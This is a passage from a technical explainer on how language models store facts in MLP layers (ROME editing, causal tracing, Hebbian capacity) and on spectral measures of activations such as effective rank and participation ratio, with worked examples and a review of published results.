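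|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Knowledge Neurons, an earlier method by Dai and colleagues, uses gradients to select individual neurons and then edits their weights. It barely changed the model's answers, whereas ROME, which can change every write vector in the layer, nearly always changed them. After ROME edited the model to say that Pierre Curie's field was medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister, but it did not say that Robert Millikan, another physicist, worked in medicine.

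ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing the city the model gives for "The Space Needle" doesn't change the landmark it gives for "The iconic landmark in Seattle", which needs a separate edit. Each edit changes what the model retrieves for one subject, whereas we would expect a person who changed their mind about where the tower is to change both answers.

### The best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues found that edits generalised best in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had shown the largest effects, and took this as support for their account. But they compared averages over many facts. If tracing shows where a particular fact is stored, it should also show which layer to edit for that fact.

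Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to a layer doesn't predict how well an edit at that layer will work. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly, and edited each one at several layers. They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, where the ROME editing method is usually applied in this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

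The result is a little less clear than these percentages suggest, because average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the variance explained by the choice of layer may come from the failure of the last one. However, the finding held when Hase and colleagues measured success on paraphrases and similar subjects instead. It also held when they tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject, like the noise used in tracing. Tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance in any of these tests.

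Hase and colleagues' explanation is that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough change in one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact, so the two groups disagree more about what tracing is useful for than about where a fact could be stored. Hase and colleagues found their hypothesis surprising because rearranging a transformer's layers can badly damage the model. Shone and Dunlap's later finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers makes the hypothesis less surprising.

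Researchers still use ROME, often without the tracing that motivated it. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applied it at a software toolkit's default layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to Mamba, an architecture with no separate MLP layers. This is possible because any linear map can serve as a key-value memory. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the edit's rank-one form can help identify the edited layer.

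Researchers still use tracing as a check. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traced facts in a two-layer toy model, found larger effects in the first MLP layer and chose that layer for its edits. By Hase and colleagues' argument, such a result shows where information about the fact passes, but the choice of which layer to edit still needs a separate test.

### An attempt to read the lookup

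ROME can change the output of a lookup, but it doesn't show how the layer performs the lookup. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain a lookup neuron by neuron in a series of posts called *Fact Finding*. They studied a simple kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays, in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers.

Early attention layers gather the parts of a name at its last token, since neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the player. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear classifier can predict the player's sport. Later attention heads carry that information to the end of the prompt.

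Nanda and colleagues could not explain how the five MLP layers match names to sports. The evidence contradicted the simplest hypothesis, that single neurons recognise whole names and write the matching sport. It only partly supported another, that the first of these layers give similar names dissimilar vectors and the later layers use those vectors to look up the sport. The researchers also trained a toy model to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels. They found it no easier to interpret, even though they knew all of its data and could generate as much as they liked.

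They suggested that there may be few understandable intermediate steps to find. A network that adds numbers can have meaningful ones, such as a carried digit. But nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so a network can memorise the pair without any intermediate result that would mean something to a person. This explains why the project didn't reach a readable account, but it doesn't prove that none exists. The argument also applies less well to facts that follow some pattern, such as the link between a person's surname and their first language.

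### Partial answers that add up

In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda argued that models often recall a fact by combining several weak contributions, none of which is enough alone. Expecting a single lookup may therefore be part of what makes facts hard to locate. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads promote properties of the Colosseum, including Rome and Italy. Others respond to the word "country" and promote countries in general. Some heads do both, and MLP layers also promote answers of the right kind.

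Suppose the subject adds 2 to the logits of "Rome" and "Italy", and the relation adds 2 to those of "Italy", "France" and "Spain". "Italy" then totals 4 and every other candidate has 2, so the model gives the right answer even though no component has selected it.

Removing a single neuron often changes little, and one reason is that many neurons can each contribute a small amount to the same answer. Suppose 60 neurons each add 0.1 logits to the lead of "Seattle" over the next-best answer, while other components reduce that lead by a total of 3 logits, leaving it at 3. Removing one neuron lowers the lead to 2.9, and the answer changes only after more than 30 are removed.

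Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They then used the J-lens to see what those neurons add to the residual stream, and found that most of them represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that models recall facts through several interpretable paths, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

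This answers the objection that facts involve too many neurons to be readable, but how well it does so depends on how loosely one judges "related". For the Space Needle, a neuron that promotes "Seattle" is clearly relevant, but one that promotes city names in general would be active on thousands of other prompts and carries no information specific to the tower. A set of such neurons explains which considerations favour "Seattle", but not fully how the model connected the Space Needle to that city, which is the step that Nanda and colleagues couldn't decode.

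### More facts than neurons

If each fact involves many neurons, each neuron must take part in many facts. Even a layer with two neurons can hold three facts. The example below uses a gated layer, where activations can be negative.

| Subject | Activations (key) | Answer | Answer vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | Paris | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Italy | (−0.5, 0.87) | Rome | (1, 0) |
| Spain | (−0.5, −0.87) | Madrid | (−0.5, −0.87) |

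W_down is the sum of three matrices, each an answer vector (as a column) times its key (as a row). Neuron 1's write vector is (−0.75, 1.30) and neuron 2's is (1.30, 0.75). For Italy, the output is −0.5 times the first plus 0.87 times the second, which is (1.5, 0). Its dot product with Rome is 1.5, and with Paris and Madrid it is −0.75. For the other two subjects, the dot product is also 1.5 with the correct answer and −0.75 with each wrong one.

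A memory built this way is called Hebbian, after the idea that connections strengthen between units that are active together. Interference between stored facts limits its capacity. Suppose the keys are random unit vectors over D neurons and the answers are random unit vectors over d output coordinates. The correct answer scores about 1, and every other stored fact adds a little noise to each score. With F facts, the noise is typically about √(F / (D × d)).

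For a layer the size of those in Llama 3 8B, which have 14,336 neurons, D × d is about 59 million. With a million facts, or about 70 per neuron, the noise is 0.13 and the highest of a million wrong scores is about 0.64, so the correct answer nearly always scores highest. With three million facts, the highest wrong score is about 1.15, so the layer gets most facts wrong.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, turned this idea into a gated MLP that works inside a transformer. They draw the read vectors at random and calculate the output weights from a formula. They count a fact as stored if the output has a higher dot product with the right answer than with any other, which is also how a language model ranks next tokens. With evenly spread embeddings, their layer needs 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than earlier constructions to store the same number of facts. Uneven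 embeddings reduce its capacity.

The rest of a model may not be able to use a fact that an MLP layer stores. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) found a trade-off between how many facts a constructed layer holds and how usable they are inside a transformer. In the later work, Garcia and colleagues' layer still needed 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than earlier constructions when it was part of a transformer block. They could also edit facts by replacing the whole MLP.

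Trained models also store facts efficiently. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people and measured how much of the information the models could recall. Capacity was about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact and levelled off near 2 bits after about 1,000. In 2025, Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits of random data per parameter.

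At 2 bits per parameter, about 800 of Llama 3 8B's neurons could store a million facts. The simple Hebbian example above uses a whole layer to store the same number, or only about a third of a bit per weight in W_down. Its capacity grows with the number of parameters at the best possible rate, but it stores much less per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models without MLP layers came close to storing 2 bits per parameter after enough training. Attention weights can evidently store facts too, so high capacity is not evidence that a model stores its facts in MLP layers.

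The constructions also differ from trained models in how readable their neurons are. When the read vectors are random, a neuron fires on an arbitrary mixture of subjects and its write vector blends their answers, so neither should be readable. Shone and Dunlap found mostly related concepts instead, so trained models probably don't rely on random storage alone. Sharing neurons between related facts could keep them readable, since a neuron that promotes "Seattle" can help with every fact whose answer is Seattle.

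### Four meanings of "stored in"

Saying that a fact is stored in part of a model can mean that the part is necessary for the answer, that it is sufficient, that editing it changes the answer, or that a researcher can read the answer from it. The two-neuron layer is small enough to check all four for one fact, that Rome is Italy's capital.

| Meaning | Test | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
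| Necessary | Set the neuron to zero | No, Rome still wins | Yes, Rome ties with Madrid |
| Sufficient | Set the other neuron to zero | No, Rome ties with Madrid | Yes, Rome wins |
| Editable | Change its write vector until Italy gives Madrid | Yes, but France then gives Rome | Yes, but Spain then gives Rome |
| Readable | Compare its write vector with the answers | No, it promotes Paris | Yes, it promotes Rome |

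Neuron 1 fails every test except editing. Changing its write vector to about (3.75, 3.90) overrides neuron 2 and makes the layer output "Madrid" for Italy, although the original answer did not depend on neuron 1. Hase and colleagues found the same thing in whole layers. The edit also damages the output for France, which shows why edits need testing on other subjects.

Causal tracing tests sufficiency only in a limited sense, because the restored vector produces the answer only when all the later layers process it. Ablating one neuron at a time tests necessity, but it can miss every neuron involved in a fact if the model has several paths to the answer. ROME tests whether a layer can be edited, while the J-lens tests only whether a neuron is readable.

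The difference matters most to someone who wants to remove a fact from a model, because the model can stop giving an answer that it still stores. Shone and Dunlap found this with most of the unlearning methods they tested.

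## Computing spectral entropy and effective dimension

The methods described so far examine one neuron, feature or fact at a time. Spectral measures instead treat all of a layer's activations as one cloud of points and estimate how many directions it spreads along. They don't need labels or a trained dictionary, but papers use the same few names for several different quantities.

### From activations to spectral entropy

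Let X be the table of activations recorded for N tokens and D neurons. The calculation has five steps.

1. Subtract each column's mean.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / (N − 1).
3. Find its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D. Rounding can produce tiny negative values, which should be set to zero.
4. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of them all, which gives the shares p₁, p₂, …, p_D.
5. Compute the spectral entropy, counting 0 ln 0 as zero:

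H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_D ln p_D)

The four tokens in the earlier scatter plot gave eigenvalues of 16/3 and 4/3. Their shares of the total are 0.8 and 0.2, so H = 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.50. This is in nats, because the logarithm is natural, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

H is zero when all the variance lies along one line. It reaches its maximum, ln D, when every direction has the same variance. For 14,336 neurons, that maximum is 9.57 nats. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small change in H can mean a large change in the number of directions used. If a layer went from using all its directions equally to using half of them equally, H would fall by 0.69 nats, or 7% of the maximum. A 2% error in an entropy of 7 nats changes the implied number of directions by about 15%.

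### Effective rank

Researchers often report e^H, the effective rank, because it can be read as a number of directions. If K directions have equal variance and the rest have none, H is ln K and the effective rank is K. If the variance is spread unevenly across the K directions, the effective rank is between 1 and K, such as 1.65 for the scatter plot.

Suppose a layer has four directions with shares (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125). Then

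H = 0.5 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 4 + 2 × 0.125 ln 8 = 1.213

and the effective rank is 3.36. In the terms that Del Giudice (2020) uses for measures of this kind, the four unequal directions are equivalent to 3.36 orthogonal ones of equal variance.

Roy and Vetterli (2007) introduced the measure in *The Effective Rank* and gave a further reason to read it as a count. If we describe R independent activation vectors jointly, choosing one of the four directions for each, there are 4^R possible combinations. As R grows, the number needed to capture nearly all the variance grows like 3.36^R, so each vector has on average 3.36 significant directions.

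### Participation ratio

The participation ratio is also a count of directions:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²) = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_D²)

For the four shares above, the participation ratio is 1 / 0.344, or 2.91. The formula in Jha and Reagen's *NerVE* has a misprint. Its first numerator squares the sum of the squared eigenvalues, when it should square the sum of the eigenvalues themselves. Code that copies this fraction would return the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which isn't a count and changes with the units. The other expressions on the same line are correct.

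We can compute the participation ratio without finding the eigenvalues. Their sum equals the sum of C's diagonal entries, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all of C's entries. In the scatter plot, both diagonal entries are 10/3 and the other two are 2, so PR = (20/3)² / 30.2 = 1.47. This form shows that, if the neurons' variances stay fixed, stronger correlations between neurons lower the participation ratio.

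The names of these measures are inconsistent across papers, so it is safer to check the formula. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) call effective rank the soft rank and the participation ratio the hard rank. But in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, Clark (2026) calls the participation ratio a "soft count".

### Why the two counts disagree

Effective rank and the participation ratio are both exponentials of Rényi entropies, a family with one adjustable number, the order q:

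S_q = ln(p₁^q + p₂^q + … + p_D^q) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, S_q approaches the ordinary entropy H, whose exponential is the effective rank. At q = 2, S_q is −ln(p₁² + … + p_D²), and its exponential is the participation ratio. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses this family as a common framework for measures of a model's representations.

At order q = 0, the exponential is the ordinary rank, which counts every nonzero eigenvalue, however small. As q grows without limit, it approaches the stable rank, 1 / p₁, which is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) shows that the stable rank equals another published measure, NE Sum, when the activations are centred.

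Lower orders therefore give more weight to small eigenvalues, as *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) notes. The appendix of *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) incorrectly states the opposite.

Effective rank (order 1) and the participation ratio (order 2) differ because they use different averages. Both average the directions' shares of the total variance, weighting each direction by its own share. The participation ratio is 1 divided by the arithmetic mean, and effective rank is 1 divided by the geometric mean. If one direction has half the variance and 999 others divide the rest equally, the large direction has a share of 0.5 and each small one has about 0.0005. The large direction gets half the weight, and the small ones together get the other half. The arithmetic mean is then 0.25, which gives a participation ratio of 4, and the geometric mean is 0.0158,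 which gives an effective rank of 63.

The participation ratio can't exceed the effective rank, because a geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. The two measures are equal when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives the same bound from Jensen's inequality.

### Three spectra compared

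The table adds a third spectrum, in which one outlier direction has 90% of the variance and 1,000 equal directions share the other 10%. The text below explains the last two rows.

| Measure | Shares 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | One direction with half, 999 with the rest | One outlier with 90%, 1,000 with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy (nats) | 1.213 | 4.147 | 1.016 |
| Ordinary rank | 4 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
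| Effective rank | 3.36 | 63.2 | 2.76 |
| Participation ratio | 2.91 | 4.00 | 1.23 |
| Stable rank | 2 | 2 | 1.11 |
| Early enrichment | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 3.83 | 927 | 738 |

The second spectrum has an effective rank of 63, but its top 63 principal directions account for only 53% of the variance, and reaching 90% takes 801 directions. Cumulative variance is therefore a better guide than effective rank to how many directions to keep.

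If the second spectrum had 99 small directions instead of 999, its effective rank would be 19.9 and its participation ratio 3.96. Adding the other 900 weak directions therefore triples the effective rank but barely changes the participation ratio. When effective rank rises and participation ratio does not, the change is mostly among the small eigenvalues.

Jha and Reagen's 2025 paper combines the two counts by rescaling each to run from 0 to 1, taking their harmonic mean and converting the result back into a number of directions. For the second spectrum this gives 6.7, which doesn't show how far apart the two counts are (4 and 63). The index is highest when every direction has equal variance, so it doesn't penalise spreading itself, although Jha and Reagen describe it as penalising both excessive spreading and collapse into a few directions.

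### What one outlier does

In the third spectrum, the 1,000 ordinary directions would have an effective rank of 1,000 on their own. Adding the outlier lowers it to 2.76. If the outlier's share is p and there are n equal directions besides it, the effective rank is

e^H = e^h × n^(1 − p), where h = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.9, the first factor is 1.38 and the second is 1,000^0.1, or 2.00, so their product is about 2.8. With a million ordinary directions instead of a thousand, the product would still be only 5.5.

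The outlier must have 9,000 times the variance of an ordinary direction, or about 95 times its standard deviation. Massive activations on a few tokens can produce an outlier this large. A low effective rank could therefore mean that the layer uses few directions, or that it uses a thousand plus one with very large variance. Recomputing the effective rank without the largest eigenvalue distinguishes these cases, since the third spectrum then gives 1,000.

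### Eigenvalues or singular values

Roy and Vetterli applied their definition to the singular values of a matrix, so the effective rank depends on which matrix is used. The singular values of the covariance matrix C are its eigenvalues, so the effective rank is unchanged, but those of the centred activation table X are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more equal, which raises the effective rank.

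The difference is small for the first spectrum (3.83 instead of 3.36) but very large for the other two. The same activations can have an effective rank of 2.76 when computed from the eigenvalues or 738 when computed from their square roots, because taking the square root reduces the ratio of the outlier to an ordinary value from 9,000 to 95.

Published work uses the name RankMe for both versions. *RankMe* (2022) proposed the measure to predict, without labels, how useful a vision model's representations would be for other tasks. Arputharaj and colleagues define it with the singular values of the activation table, while Li and colleagues use covariance eigenvalues, the convention used below. The mix-up also affects a bound stated by Skean and colleagues, that effective rank is at most the exponential of the matrix entropy. When effective rank is computed from the singular values of X, it is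 at least that large.

### Early enrichment and decay rate

Early enrichment measures how top-heavy a spectrum is. Marbut, McKinney-Bock and Wheeler (2022), in *Reliable Measures of Spread in High Dimensional Latent Spaces*, proposed it under the name eigenvalue early enrichment (EEE). Let S_k be the total share of the k largest eigenvalues. If every direction had equal variance, S_k would be k / D, so EEE adds up the excess:

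EEE = (2 / D) × [(S₁ − 1/D) + (S₂ − 2/D) + … + (S_D − D/D)]

For the first spectrum, the cumulative shares are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. They exceed 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 by 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 and 0, which sum to 0.625, so EEE = 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.31. This is the same calculation as the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality, with eigenvalues in place of incomes.

Unlike the entropy and the participation ratio, EEE depends on directions with no variance. Adding four silent neurons to the first example leaves the effective rank at 3.36 but raises EEE from 0.31 to 0.66. This helps measure how much of the available space a layer uses, but it makes comparisons between layers of different widths harder to interpret.

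The power-law decay rate α measures how quickly the spectrum decays. If λᵢ is proportional to i^(−α), a plot of ln λᵢ against ln i is a straight line with slope −α. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) found such spectra in the intermediate layers of several vision networks, and reported that networks with α close to 1 tended to do better on other tasks.

Li and colleagues point out that α, unlike effective rank, doesn't change with the number of dimensions. If α is 1, a layer with 3,072 neurons has an effective rank of 361 and a participation ratio of 45. With 14,336 neurons, these values rise to 919 and 63. A wider layer can therefore have a higher effective rank even when its spectrum follows the same curve.

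The weakness of α is that the researcher has to choose which eigenvalues to fit. Arputharaj and colleagues leave out the first nine eigenvalues and the last tenth of the spectrum. This gives the second and third spectra an α of zero, the same as a spectrum of a thousand equal eigenvalues, because the fit excludes the only eigenvalue that differs. Jha and Reagen avoid power-law fits in *NerVE* partly because a fixed fitting range covers a different fraction of the spectrum at each width. Plotting the whole spectrum beside the fitted line would show which eigenvalues the fit leaves out.

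### The divergence between two spectra

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two spectra, such as those before and after the nonlinearity. Let P and Q be their lists of shares, each sorted from largest to smallest, and let M be the average of the two lists. Then

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = p₁ ln(p₁/m₁) + … + p_D ln(p_D/m_D)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) between two spectra is zero when they have the same shares and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. If P is (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125) and Q is four equal shares, their average M is (0.375, 0.25, 0.1875, 0.1875) and JS is about 0.042.

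Sorting matches eigenvalues by size and ignores their directions. Suppose neuron A has variance 4 and neuron B has variance 1 before the nonlinearity, and the two values swap afterwards. Both sorted, normalised spectra are (0.8, 0.2), so JS is zero despite the swap. Jha and Reagen interpret a divergence near zero, along with little change in EEE, as a sign that the nonlinearity is acting almost like the identity. That is one possible explanation, but checking it requires comparing the directions.

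None of these measures depends on the total variance, because multiplying every eigenvalue by the same number leaves each one's share of the total unchanged. *NerVE* recommends the participation ratio over spectral entropy when total variance matters, but this contradicts its statement that both are scale-invariant. Reporting the sum of the eigenvalues separately is a better way to capture total variance.

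### Why no spectral measure can identify features

Let R be a rotation of the activation space, so that RᵀR = I. Rotating every centred activation vector turns the covariance matrix C into RCRᵀ. If v is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, then

(RCRᵀ)(Rv) = RCv = λ(Rv)

so Rv is an eigenvector of the new matrix with the same eigenvalue. This holds for every eigenvector, and the whole spectrum is therefore unchanged. Roy and Vetterli prove the corresponding property for effective rank, and the argument covers every measure in this section because each depends only on the eigenvalues.

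In the scatter plot, the two neurons have equal variances and are correlated. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives two uncorrelated neurons with variances 16/3 and 4/3. If the two principal directions were features, each would be spread over both neurons before the rotation and align with a different neuron after it. The effective rank is 1.65 in both cases.

Spectral measures thus leave out the very property that makes neuron axes special, which is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

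One partial check is to compute the same entropy from the neurons' own variances, the diagonal entries of C. This entropy can't be lower than the spectral entropy, and the two are equal only when the principal directions line up with neurons. In the scatter plot, the neurons' variances give an effective count of 2 before the rotation and 1.65 after it. But principal directions aren't necessarily features, so even perfect alignment wouldn't show that each neuron has one meaning.

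We also can't tell from the spectrum what a direction means. The covariance matrix doesn't depend on the order of the activation vectors, so swapping the vectors recorded on French text with those recorded on Python code wouldn't change any eigenvalue. To find out what a direction responds to, we have to look at the tokens that produced the activations.

The spectrum also doesn't show whether the model uses a direction. It is calculated without W_down, so setting every write vector to zero would remove the layer's entire output but leave its hidden spectrum unchanged. High variance isn't a reliable sign of use either. When Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from several models' final vectors, accuracy on a science question set barely changed.

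A high effective rank is also weak evidence of a good representation. Arputharaj and colleagues compared measures on 260 vision models and six datasets, and found that intrinsic dimension, which counts dimensions along curved surfaces instead of straight directions, predicted accuracy best. Every measure's reliability depended on the architecture and training objective. One spectral measure, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, seemed to predict accuracy only because of how they had fitted their linear classifier. The correlation vanished when they classified each image by its nearest neighbours instead.

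### Rescaling neurons does change the spectrum

Multiplying a gated neuron's linear read vector by 10 and dividing its write vector by 10 doesn't change the model's output, but it makes the neuron's activation 10 times larger and its variance 100 times larger.

If two uncorrelated neurons both have variance 1, their effective rank is 2. Rescaling the first by a factor of 10 in this way changes the variances to 100 and 1 and lowers the effective rank to 1.06, although the layer still computes the same function. The same rescaling works in a plain ReLU layer, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

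Clark makes a related point about the participation ratio, which depends on the choice of variables because it describes a linear subspace. For an MLP layer, one remedy is to multiply each activation by the length of its neuron's write vector before computing the covariance matrix. Each column then measures how far the neuron moves the residual stream, and it stays the same if the activations are scaled up and the write vector is scaled down by the same factor. This is worth doing when comparing models, since their hidden spectra could otherwise differ because of neuron scaling that doesn't affect the layer's output.

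### Other quantities called spectral entropy

"Spectral entropy" sometimes refers to the entropy of a Fourier spectrum. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 9,973. He treated the weights as a function of the input number, measured the share of their power at each frequency, computed the entropy of those shares and divided it by ln 9,973. A value of 1 means the power is spread evenly over all frequencies, and a value near 0 means one frequency dominates.

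In two models that learned to generalise, the entropy of the embedding weights fell from nearly 1 to about 0.6. But low entropy doesn't prove that a model has learned to generalise, since the entropy of the output weights fell to 0.09 in a model that never did better than chance. The entropy also depends on the order of the inputs, because renumbering them would change the Fourier spectrum. It would not change the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix.

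Matrix entropy is closely related to spectral entropy. It is the entropy of the eigenvalues of K = ZZᵀ, scaled to sum to one, where each row of Z is a vector from the model. K has the same nonzero eigenvalues as ZᵀZ, so the token-by-token and neuron-by-neuron matrices give the same entropy. The result does depend on which vectors are included in Z and whether the researcher subtracts their mean.

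Skean and colleagues define two versions. Prompt entropy uses the token vectors of a single prompt, while dataset entropy uses one average vector per prompt. If ten prompts each consisted of one repeated word, different for each prompt, and the model always gave the same word the same vector, prompt entropy would be zero for every prompt, but dataset entropy could be as high as ln 10. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) builds K from the tokens of a single generated response, on the theory that their vectors lie along a few directions when the response is coherent and spread over many when it is uncertain.

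The number of tokens limits the effective rank, so prompts of different lengths aren't directly comparable. Neither definition of matrix entropy subtracts the mean. For the scatter plot, not subtracting it lowers the entropy from 0.50 to 0.18 and the effective rank from 1.65 to 1.20.

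## What activation spectra have shown in pretrained models

Jha and Reagen trained their own models for two studies, *NerVE* and an earlier one on layer width, and measured spectra inside the MLP layers. Most other researchers have measured the residual stream, which gives only indirect evidence about MLP layers.

### What the nonlinearity does

The main model in *NerVE* is a 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code. Jha and Reagen recorded each MLP layer's activations before and after the nonlinearity at many points during training. Before the nonlinearity, a few directions accounted for most of the variance. After the nonlinearity, spectral entropy and the participation ratio were higher and early enrichment was lower, so the variance was spread more evenly over more directions. They found the same pattern with ReLU instead of GELU, and in MLP-Mixer,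 an image model with MLP layers but no attention.

They describe the nonlinearity as reawakening inactive directions. Some of this would happen in any layer of this shape. GPT-2's 3,072 pre-activations are computed from a 768-entry vector, so they can vary along at most 768 directions. The nonlinearity bends this flat subspace, which lets the post-activations spread over more than 768 directions.

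For example, suppose two neurons have opposite read vectors, so that their pre-activations are always (z, −z). If z is equally often −1, 0 and 1, the three points lie on one line and the participation ratio is 1. ReLU turns them into (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), which form a triangle, so the participation ratio rises to 1.6 without any training.

The size of the increase is more informative than the fact that it occurs. In the trained GPT-2, the median layer's post-activations had a participation ratio of 1,002, which is higher than the maximum possible for the pre-activations. Comparing this with a randomly initialised copy of the model would show how much of the increase is learned.

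The ReLU model's spectrum settled sooner, but the GELU model ended with a higher participation ratio and a slightly lower perplexity (2.714 against 2.774). Both perplexities are low because code is predictable. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a value of 2.7 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

The link between a flat spectrum and good performance was weaker in MLP-Mixer, which has two kinds of MLP layer. The version with the flattest spectrum used GELU in one kind and ReLU in the other. Jha and Reagen's table lists its accuracy as 66.99%, compared with 67.86% for the version with the two functions swapped, although their text describes the version with the flattest spectrum as the most accurate.

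### Removing LayerNorm

GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, a normalisation step, before each attention and MLP layer. Jha and Reagen trained versions without LayerNorm to see whether the nonlinearity could partly replace it.

| Nonlinearity | Perplexity with LayerNorm | Perplexity without |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 2.714 | 3.223 |
| ReLU | 2.774 | 2.988 |

Without LayerNorm, the first six layers of the GELU model had nearly all their variance in a few directions, and the nonlinearity barely changed the spectrum. In the first two layers of the ReLU-type models, the nonlinearity raised the participation ratio by a factor of 20 to 300. Performance also fell much less with ReLU, and Jha and Reagen conclude that ReLU partly makes up for the missing normalisation.

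One possible reason is that ReLU works the same way at any input scale, since doubling the input always doubles the output. GELU is almost linear close to zero, so it would add hardly any new directions if the pre-activations became very small without LayerNorm. Recording the size of the pre-activations would test this.

Jha and Reagen also tried constraining the MLP weights in a third model without LayerNorm, which used leaky ReLU (a ReLU that lets a fraction of each negative value through). Without constraints, its perplexity was 3.081. Limiting how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector lowered perplexity to 3.000, with a participation ratio of about 200. Fixing the lengths of the weight vectors instead raised perplexity to 3.122, even though the model then used about three times as many directions, with a participation ratio above 600. Jha and Reagen point out that a few directions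 still dominated this model's spectrum, which was visible in the early enrichment but not in the participation ratio.

### Position encoding and optimisers

Rotary position encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on their position, which lets attention account for the distance between tokens. Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2 on 26 billion tokens of web text, both with this encoding and without any position encoding. Perplexity was 15.20 with the encoding and 16.78 without it. Without the encoding, the participation ratio of the MLP layers fell in the middle and later parts of the network.

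They interpret this as a collapse that wastes the model's depth. However, position encoding acts in the attention layers, so the MLP spectra changed because their inputs did. A model with poor information about word order would predict worse whatever its MLP layers did, and it might also give them less varied inputs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the collapse causes the bad predictions or only accompanies them.

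The largest differences in perplexity came from changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. AdamW, a variant of Adam, is the standard optimiser. Muon and Dion adjust each weight matrix's update so that the update is about equally strong in every direction it affects.

| Optimiser | 350M parameters, 512-token context | 160M, 512 tokens | 160M, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
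| AdamW | 33.24 | 39.26 | 34.33 |
| Dion | 27.68 | 33.60 | 29.34 |
| Muon | 25.68 | 30.95 | 27.09 |

With AdamW, the pre-activations of the early layers collapsed onto a few directions. The nonlinearity then raised the participation ratio by a large factor, but it was still lower than with Muon. With Muon, the pre-activations were already well spread and the nonlinearity changed them little. Jha and Reagen call the AdamW pattern "repair" and the Muon pattern "refinement". A large increase across the nonlinearity is therefore not a good sign in itself. For example, a layer that goes from 10 directions to 200 has a twentyfold increase but still ends up with fewer than a layer that goes from 400 to 600.

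This is a useful description of how the optimisers differ, but weaker evidence that flat spectra improve prediction. Muon is designed to even out its updates, so we would expect it to produce flatter spectra even if its advantage had another cause. Jha and Reagen also argue that the middle layers matter most, because ranking the three optimisers by participation ratio in those layers gave the same order as ranking them by perplexity. Dion, by contrast, had high participation ratios in its early layers but not the best perplexity. But three optimisers can be ranked in only six ways, so any one group of layers has a one in six chance of matching the perplexity ranking by luck.

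### What happens when the layer is widened

Jha and Reagen (2025) asked how many of the extra directions a wider MLP layer uses. They trained Llama-style models of three nominal sizes on web text. For each size, they fixed the residual stream width d and tried eight MLP widths D, from d to 8d. They fitted a power law in which the number of directions used is proportional to D^β. Doubling the width doubles this number if β is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.33 if β is 0.41.

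| Model | β for effective rank | β for participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
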